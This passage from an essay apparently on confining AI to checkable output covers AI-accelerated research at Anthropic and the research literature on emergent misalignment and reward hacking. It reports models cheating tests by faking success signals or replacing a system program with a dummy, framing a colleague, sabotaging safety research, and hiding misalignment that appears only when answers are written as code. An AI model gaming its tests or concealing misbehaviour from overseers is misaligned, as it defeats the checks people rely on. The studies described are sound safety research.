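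Measuring effort is no easier. Most researchers count papers or employees, but companies also use ideas from universities and from other fields of AI. If that outside research grew more slowly than the companies' own staff, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, replaces the single condition with two. Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough. Efficiency is the output per chip on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

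He estimates the return on efficiency by dividing its growth by the growth in research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both rates are in logarithms per year, so 0.86 means that staff multiplied by about 2.4 each year. For capability he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and obtains a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of runaway progress, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

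His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which could easily reverse the result. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, AI labour can sustain acceleration only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances, a possibility they consider fairly implausible. If σ is 1, sustained acceleration requires (1 − γ) × r > 1. If compute's weight, γ, is two thirds, r must exceed 3, which is well above most central estimates.

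Confinement adds an obstacle of its own. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI may do, H the number of human researchers, and σ now the elasticity between different research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity can never exceed

H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

however efficient the AI becomes. He doesn't discuss confinement, but a rule that permanently barred AI from 40% of the tasks would fix α at 0.6. With his value of 0.61 for σ, research capacity could then rise to at most about 10 times its level with people alone. That would be a very large speed-up, but the capability condition would fail and progress could not go on accelerating.

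### A head start without a loop

The objection to confinement depends only on the claim that AI will speed up AI research. Writers on this subject often confuse this with the claim that the speed-up will sustain itself, and only that second claim requires r to exceed 1.

A rough calculation gives the size of a single speed-up. Suppose that a confined AI makes research 2.2 times as productive, as in the example of Amdahl's law, and then never improves. At the growth rate Tadepalli uses, companies would have reached 2.2 times their present research effort through hiring in

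ln(2.2) / 0.86 = 0.92 years,

or about 11 months. Under the growth equation, software therefore ends up about 11 months ahead of where it would have been, and the lead then stops growing. Software accounts for only 46% of the growth in time horizons in the estimate that Tadepalli adopts, with larger amounts of compute supplying the rest. That reduces the lead in overall capability to about five months. If AI took over 90% of the work at ten times the speed, S would be 5.3 and the overall lead about 11 months.

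These figures assume that research compute does not hold back the extra effort. If it does, the lead is shorter. The same speed-up gives a longer lead if hiring slows down, because companies would then take longer to reach that level of effort without AI. A lead of several months seems enough to make a modest form of the third premise true, though it would make little difference to a safety plan that needs ten more years.

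A self-sustaining loop would make the lead grow instead of levelling off. A permanently confined AI probably could not sustain such a loop alone, because people would always have to do part of the research. But if its owners used the head start to build an unconfined successor, the successor could take over the tasks people still did, and the limit on α would no longer apply.

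## What has been measured inside AI companies

The calculations in the last section used assumed shares of work and data from outside the companies. The best evidence for the third premise now comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. METR could publish much of its evidence for the faster pace but very little of its evidence that AI is the cause.

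### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's private data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the extracts in thezvi, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the history of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

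To measure the pace of progress, METR used a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the ECI. Its method assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness with which results improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

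To detect an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR put the break at October 2025 and found a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores that rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, for example, would give that ratio. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

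METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures, and METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

Some of those doubts are about the tests. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower, or it could be faster than the index suggests, since METR found that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez, who presented the findings in a podcast episode for the careers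 organisation 80,000 Hours, gives METR's example of mathematics, where scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Any statement that capability is growing twice as fast also depends on how the index is calculated. A point on the index has no natural size, unlike a kilometre or a dollar, so a different formula from the one above could space the same models differently and give a different ratio. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a ratio of about two. One odd test or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but "two years of progress in one" still describes only scores on the index.

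### Why METR credits AI with most of it

A company can progress faster because it buys more chips, hires more people, finds better data or makes a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 but don't explain well why the faster pace has lasted. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

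The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI then makes progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. With METR's low figure of 1.3 in place of 2, the same calculation gives about 1.2, and with its high figure of 3 it gives about 2.1.

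Even the middle value makes the third premise true. At that pace, each year of work with AI adds about 0.8 years of progress at the old rate, or nearly ten months. In the last section's example, a single speed-up gave an overall lead of about five months, which then stopped growing.

METR could share only a few of its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers at Anthropic also described how AI had changed their work, and one said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still mostly direct this work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions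 to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

The timing and the interviews would be weak evidence by themselves. Epoch AI found that the best score in its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, an earlier acceleration of about the same size. This was roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and the use of reinforcement learning increased. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research, and the AECI alone cannot rule out a similar cause in 2025.

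Anthropic redacted METR's case against such explanations. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

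METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of training data or of chips for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but it is not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

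Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

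Part of the problem is that "productive" can mean several things. An engineer who gets twelve charts from an agent in the time one used to take may report a twelvefold gain, even if she would otherwise have made only one. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools reported working 3 times as fast at the median, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

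Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, it was very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful at the time.

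Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. As an illustration, suppose that AI makes a share p of research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Solving Amdahl's law for p gives

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k).

With S = 2 and k = 12, p is 0.5 / 0.917, or about 55%. METR's low estimate of 1.3 would require a share of 25%, and its high estimate of 3 would require 73%. These shares are calculated, not measured, but they show that the two reports are consistent if the employees were thinking of roughly half of the work, such as writing code and running experiments.

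Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reconciles the figures in another way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold gain in progress would require a gain of about tenfold in researchers' labour. She starts from the fact that capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms supply a share s of the growth and the training runs grow no faster than before, then to double the total, algorithmic progress must become

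1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn require labour and research compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that output is proportional to the square root of each, so increasing output 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the required increase in labour is about 10 times, though she considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many employees would achieve less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as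 much done per hour as one person.

Cotra's formula is the last section's case with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double output, less than the 2.5 to 3 times that a full doubling of progress would require. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, the stricter estimates of the compute bottleneck look doubtful. They could still be correct if AI has also greatly increased the useful work done on existing chips, for example through faster kernels and fewer failed runs.

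If Amdahl's law describes the situation, most of the speed-up comes from tasks such as coding, which a confined AI might still be allowed to do. If Cotra's explanation is right, the speed-up requires AI to make nearly all of a researcher's labour more productive, including reading, thinking and planning, and a confined AI would provide much less of that help.

### What the companies count themselves

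Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its projects) in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. This share doesn't measure how much sooner the research was finished. If Claude only wrote code that people would have written just as quickly, the share could reach 80% with no gain in speed.

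Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate what this increase implies for research as a whole. If each line is as useful as a line written before 2025, all of his economic models predict that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's effective output. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the code is as useful as before. In the GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose far more than releases did.

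A third figure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from end to end while people supervise. Anthropic puts this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. The August figure is compatible with METR's finding that the most important contributions still need people, because the work Claude leads may include none of those contributions.

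In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The security news site Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's next target is to build a model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment research.

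Nobody outside the companies has checked most of these numbers. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking ahead of its rivals, but Anthropic also had a reason to report a smaller speedup, because it has promised in its safety policy to take new precautions once AI has doubled the pace of its research. In August it published a document saying that AI had not yet sped up its progress by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

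### The sceptics after November

Several estimates made shortly before METR published its figure were lower. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. This is consistent with METR's figure, because 1.5x was a minimum and lies within METR's range, but METR's figure is now the best single estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and has since said that he was seriously wrong.

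In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam cited, among other evidence, OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he read as flat. METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment does not refute his point about OpenAI. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a large gain on the NanoGPT speedrun, but that contest has an automatic scorer, which much real research lacks.

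METR's data are a much better answer to anyone who sees no acceleration in the public record. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks that argument fails once unreleased models are included. Outsiders can still learn something from public models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

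Toby Ord, a philosopher, accepts the unreleased scores but interprets them differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump. He estimates that without that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the invented numbers used earlier, the scores rose by 19 points in a year instead of 10. If the larger run supplied 5 of those 19 points, 14 remain, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. This argument would be weaker if training runs repeatedly grew in size, because the jumps would then be part of the trend.

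Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. A reader who gives no weight to METR's judgement is therefore left with a speed-up of about 1.4 to 1.9 times and little evidence about its cause.

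Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with those companies, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If it was catching up, part of the gain would come from methods that others already had, and the frontier as a whole would have accelerated less. But Tadepalli, whose model of self-improvement appeared in the last section, tested METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it instead.

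Another sceptical argument is that the acceleration may not sustain itself. Cunningham and others judged in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for this. METR's assessment weakens the argument, because it found a larger effect than METR's staff had expected and no strong diminishing returns. But it does not refute the argument, because METR measured how much faster progress has become, and a company can work at a steady doubled pace without any self-sustaining loop.

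### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra thinks a self-sustaining loop is a reasonable default expectation, and she argues that naively extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

Rodriguez describes what such compounding might look like. Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. It might make the next two years' worth in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. The later periods form the series

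6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

so an unlimited number of steps would fit into the following year. Something would stop the process before that, but the arithmetic shows how a twofold speed-up today can lead to such an early date.

The result depends on the assumption that each step takes half as long as the last. The growth equation from the last section gives a rough test of this assumption, for the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At the historical rate that Tadepalli uses, two years of progress multiply software efficiency by

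e^(2 × 0.92) = 6.3.

If λ is 1, each step takes half as long as the one before only when the ratio r is about 1.6. If r is 1.2, a 12-month step would be followed by one of 8.8 months, and all the steps after the 12-month one would together take nearly three years. If r is 0.8, the next step would take 19 months and progress would slow. The published estimates of r are compatible with all three outcomes.

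METR's measurement cannot yet distinguish between them. METR fitted one straight line to the scores after October 2025, which gives the year's average pace but does not show whether the pace was still rising at the end. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, and Cotra would add that holding a doubled pace steady already requires growing help from AI. But a year of data from one company is a short record for projecting an explosion.

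The people who replied to the findings mostly moved towards Cotra's view without fully adopting her extrapolation. Greenblatt said the report made superintelligence in one to two years seem considerably more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid progress and changed his forecast only a little, and he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may appear. These forecasts deserve some weight because the people making them are well informed, but they are not measurements, and several of these people had underestimated the speed-up.

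### What a confined AI would have contributed

All these figures come from general-purpose models that employees could use as they liked. Claude wrote code and ran experiments at Anthropic, but it could also discuss a plan, read a paper or explain a failed run in English. No company has published how much of its speed-up came from each of these uses.

The measurements give an upper limit on how much the same models would speed up research if they were confined to checkable output. The same people using the same model under that restriction should not progress faster than they do now, because they can already ask for checkable output whenever they want. The limit applies only to models of this ability, so a later, more capable AI could contribute more under confinement than Claude does today without it.

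The work that the rule excludes determines how far below the limit a confined AI would fall. In the Amdahl illustration, AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doubles the pace. Excluding a third of that share would reduce the speed-up from 2 to 1.5, and excluding two thirds would reduce it to 1.2. A rule that allows any program with an automatic score might leave a speed-up near 1.5. A rule that requires proofs would probably leave one closer to 1.2 or lower, since proofs do not cover most experiments.

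A company could measure this directly by giving some research teams only the code and scores an AI produces, giving others the full assistant, and comparing their progress over several months. The teams would need similar projects and equal research compute, and the company would need a better measure of their results than the amount of code they merged.

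## Whether training on code keeps a system narrow

Nearly all the systems that have sped up AI development so far were general-purpose models used to write code. A rule that limits such a model to code restricts its output but doesn't remove what it has learned. Some supporters of confinement hope for an AI that knows only its technical subject and could do little harm outside it even if the rule failed.

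### Two ways to build a confined prover

A company that wants an AI to produce only Lean proofs can put a proof checker behind a general-purpose model, as Serbanuta and colleagues did with Claude Opus 5.5. If somebody removes the checker, the same model can write a persuasive letter or plan a fraud. The company could instead train a new model on formal mathematics alone. Without its checker, that model would only produce more invalid proofs.

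The provability oracle needs only the first design, because its safety comes from outputting only a single bit. Hubinger's STEM AI needs something like the second, because he wanted a system that does not model people. Any plan in which people read what the AI writes and rely on its inability to manipulate them also needs something like the second, since a proof that a program is correct does not show how its comments will affect a reader.

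The part of AlphaProof that searches for proofs comes close to the second design. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which learns formal mathematics by reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the developers automatically translated 80 million statements into formal language and that the system then learned to prove them. Lean could check each attempt without human help. But the translation required a program that could understand ordinary mathematical writing, so even this prover depended on a broader system for its training problems.

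Narrow training can therefore produce a strong specialist, but it is unclear how far it can go. AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia. The best results on verified programs, described earlier, came from general-purpose models. That may mean broad training is necessary, or only that companies have put most of their money into broad models.

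### What else improves when a model learns mathematics

Developers might try to get the benefits of narrowness more cheaply by taking a broad model and training it further only on mathematics or code. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how further training on mathematics affects a model's other abilities. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had finished only its main training run, and trained two versions on the same mathematics problems. One was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. Scores are percentages.

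| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

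The version trained by reinforcement learning improved on all six tests, although its training covered only mathematics, while the version trained by imitation got much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's internal activity and next-token probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning changes a model less because it rewards answers that the model already produces some of the time.

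The planning scores probably exaggerate the transfer. Both methods raised them about sixfold, but a model that has just finished its main training run often fails only because it doesn't answer in the required form. The gains in programming and science are more convincing, because the model already did fairly well on those tests.

Other studies found less transfer to tasks that depend on knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models further trained only on mathematics or code gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar limit for open-ended tasks such as conversation, where training against an automatic check soon stopped helping. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took models trained in one of four domains, tested them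 on the other three, and found that they outperformed the original model in nine of the twelve pairs. Every kind of training improved general reasoning, but none helped much with database queries.

Training on code can also improve a model's other skills. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only on fixing faults in real software, and the model improved on five other tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

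All these models had learned from broad text before the experiments began. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that transfer helped most in mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text, while less familiar domains needed their own training data. Practice on mathematics therefore seems to make a model better at using what it already knows. A model trained only on code from the start would have no medical knowledge, so these studies give little reason to expect it to become good at medicine. But they show that a developer can't keep a broad model narrow by choosing only technical material for the last stage of training.

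### Insecure code and bad character

Further training on code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in these unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

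The model didn't always behave like this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The team's controls suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect was among the strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for programming.

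Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training on code would affect answers about medicine. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that had become more active after the harmful training. One of them corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model removed most of the malice.

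The network seems to have learned about such characters long before anyone gave it insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) report that a network can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but researchers have to add a penalty to make it do so. General misalignment fits the training examples better and is more robust to disturbances.

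If this account is right, a model that had never read about villains might have no such character to adopt. Narrow training would then have a safety advantage over restricting output. The experiments don't test this, because they all used models trained on broad text.

Schreiber and Goldstein later reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to separate misalignment caused by the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. The misalignment usually appeared after the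 models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill.

Wang and colleagues also found that training their misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples made it behave normally again. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can seem repaired and still be misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they asked it to write its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned. Some models still failed this way after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

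This result matters more for a confined AI than for an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot works in many settings and may rarely meet the cue, but an AI limited to code would meet such cues often. If its developers test its character only through conversation, they may see good behaviour that it doesn't show when it writes code.

### Models that learn to cheat their tests

No company would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but developers routinely train models to pass automatic tests, and the coding agents described earlier sometimes cheated on theirs. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of this kind of cheating, called reward hacking. The researchers first told a model about several tricks, either in its instructions or through invented articles in its training text. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests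 ran. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's actual training process.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the model that learned these tricks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Its rewards had come only from coding tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: stopping the cheating itself, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but its cheating no longer goes against its makers' wishes, so it is less likely to generalise from cheating to other misbehaviour.

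Other teams have tried to reproduce the result on models that anyone can download, with mixed success.

- Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Those trained on a version without the loopholes did not, and inoculation prompting also prevented the effect. Articles presenting reward hacking as acceptable, added before the training, made models praise reward hacking but left them more misaligned than the cheaters that had not read them.
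- Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, work at the UK's AI Security Institute and trained four models of different sizes. Cheating was easy to produce, but broader misalignment was patchy. One small model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. Some of its bad behaviour may have had another cause, because a comparison model trained without the loopholes also got slightly worse.
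- Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of tasks and never told them about the tricks. Both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and once replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Neither model showed any increase in broader misalignment.

The difference may come from how the models learned about cheating. Anthropic and the two teams that found some broader misalignment all described the tricks to their models. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such descriptions may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a trait of a bad character, whereas a model that discovers the tricks may just learn them as useful techniques. Both of their models became misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, so immunity to misalignment doesn't explain the result. But they acknowledge that their training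 may have been too short or poorly tuned.

A model can learn to cheat from examples, without reading an article about cheating. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that let them compare a program's test results with the mathematically correct answer. A model learned to cheat when only 1% of the examples it imitated contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse and spread it to other domains.

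These findings support using strict checks rather than loose ones. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of test cases. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models trained without loopholes stayed about as well behaved as before. But a rule that admits anything with a good score encourages this kind of training.

### The hope that ignorance of people makes an AI safer

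The idea that an AI should know little about people is older than these experiments. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set it out in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), arguing mainly that such an AI's work is easier to audit. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system and people inspect the design. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. An AI that also knows what impresses the inspectors may produce designs that look better than they are.

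Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Let g be the share of designs that are good, a the chance that a good design passes inspection, and b the chance that a bad one does. Then

P(good, given that it passes) = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b).

If half the designs are good, and 90% of the good ones pass while 10% of the bad ones pass by accident, then 90% of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad designs that pass to 60%, then only 60% of the designs that pass are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

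Kumar and Garrabrant add that an AI with a good psychological model of people is a short step from manipulating them, and that a programming error in such a system could have much worse results. But they acknowledge that it is hard to describe a useful task exactly without relying on the AI to understand what people mean. Critics have since pointed out that people can't easily supervise an AI's reasoning without teaching it something about its supervisors.

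A proof checker already audits an AI's output independently, because it has no tastes for the AI to exploit. Keeping the AI ignorant of people therefore adds little protection when a proof checker reviews the output, but a great deal when people do. Code falls in between, since engineers often read a program before they run it.

### The people in ordinary code

A model trained only on code would still learn about people, because programmers write for one another and for their users. A comment may warn a colleague not to touch a function because the finance department depends on it. The software data used in *SWE-RL* include pull requests, in which people propose changes to a program and explain them. A model could even learn a little about manipulation from the code for a shop's website, if the site offers a discount to customers who try to cancel a subscription and the code records which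 wording persuaded the most people to stay.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that Python could replace up to half of a small language model's training text without hurting its performance on the language tasks tested. At least half of the training data was ordinary text, so this doesn't show what a model would learn from code alone.

Developers could delete the comments from the training code, rename the variables and leave out anything with a user interface, but much information about people would remain. Tax software reflects how people earn money, and calendar software reflects when they work. Kumar and Garrabrant noticed that puzzles, too, contain some information about whoever designed them. The same must be true of the 80 million statements used to train AlphaProof, though a model surely learns much less about people from a theorem about prime numbers than from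 a checkout page.

How much this leakage matters is uncertain. Talking an engineer into disabling a safeguard would take much more than knowing that users dislike long forms. A company could measure the leakage by training one model on ordinary code, another on stripped code and a third on formal mathematics, then testing how well each predicts people's choices. The models would have to be large, since small ones might fail the test because they lack general ability.

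A further disadvantage of training on code, which mathematics largely lacks, is that the model learns how computers work and where programs fail. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about an AI breaking into secure systems as well as manipulating people. GPT-OSS needed no understanding of psychology to replace a system program with a dummy. A system trained only on code might be worse than a general-purpose model at deceiving its operators but could still be very good at attacking their computers.

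Knowing that an AI's job is to write code is therefore little help in predicting what else it can do or how it will behave. To make the system itself narrow, its developers would have to control everything it learned from the start, which is more feasible with formal mathematics than with ordinary code. They would also have to give up much of what makes current models useful to programmers, including the ability to read a request in English.

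## Whether the risk is removed, reduced or moved

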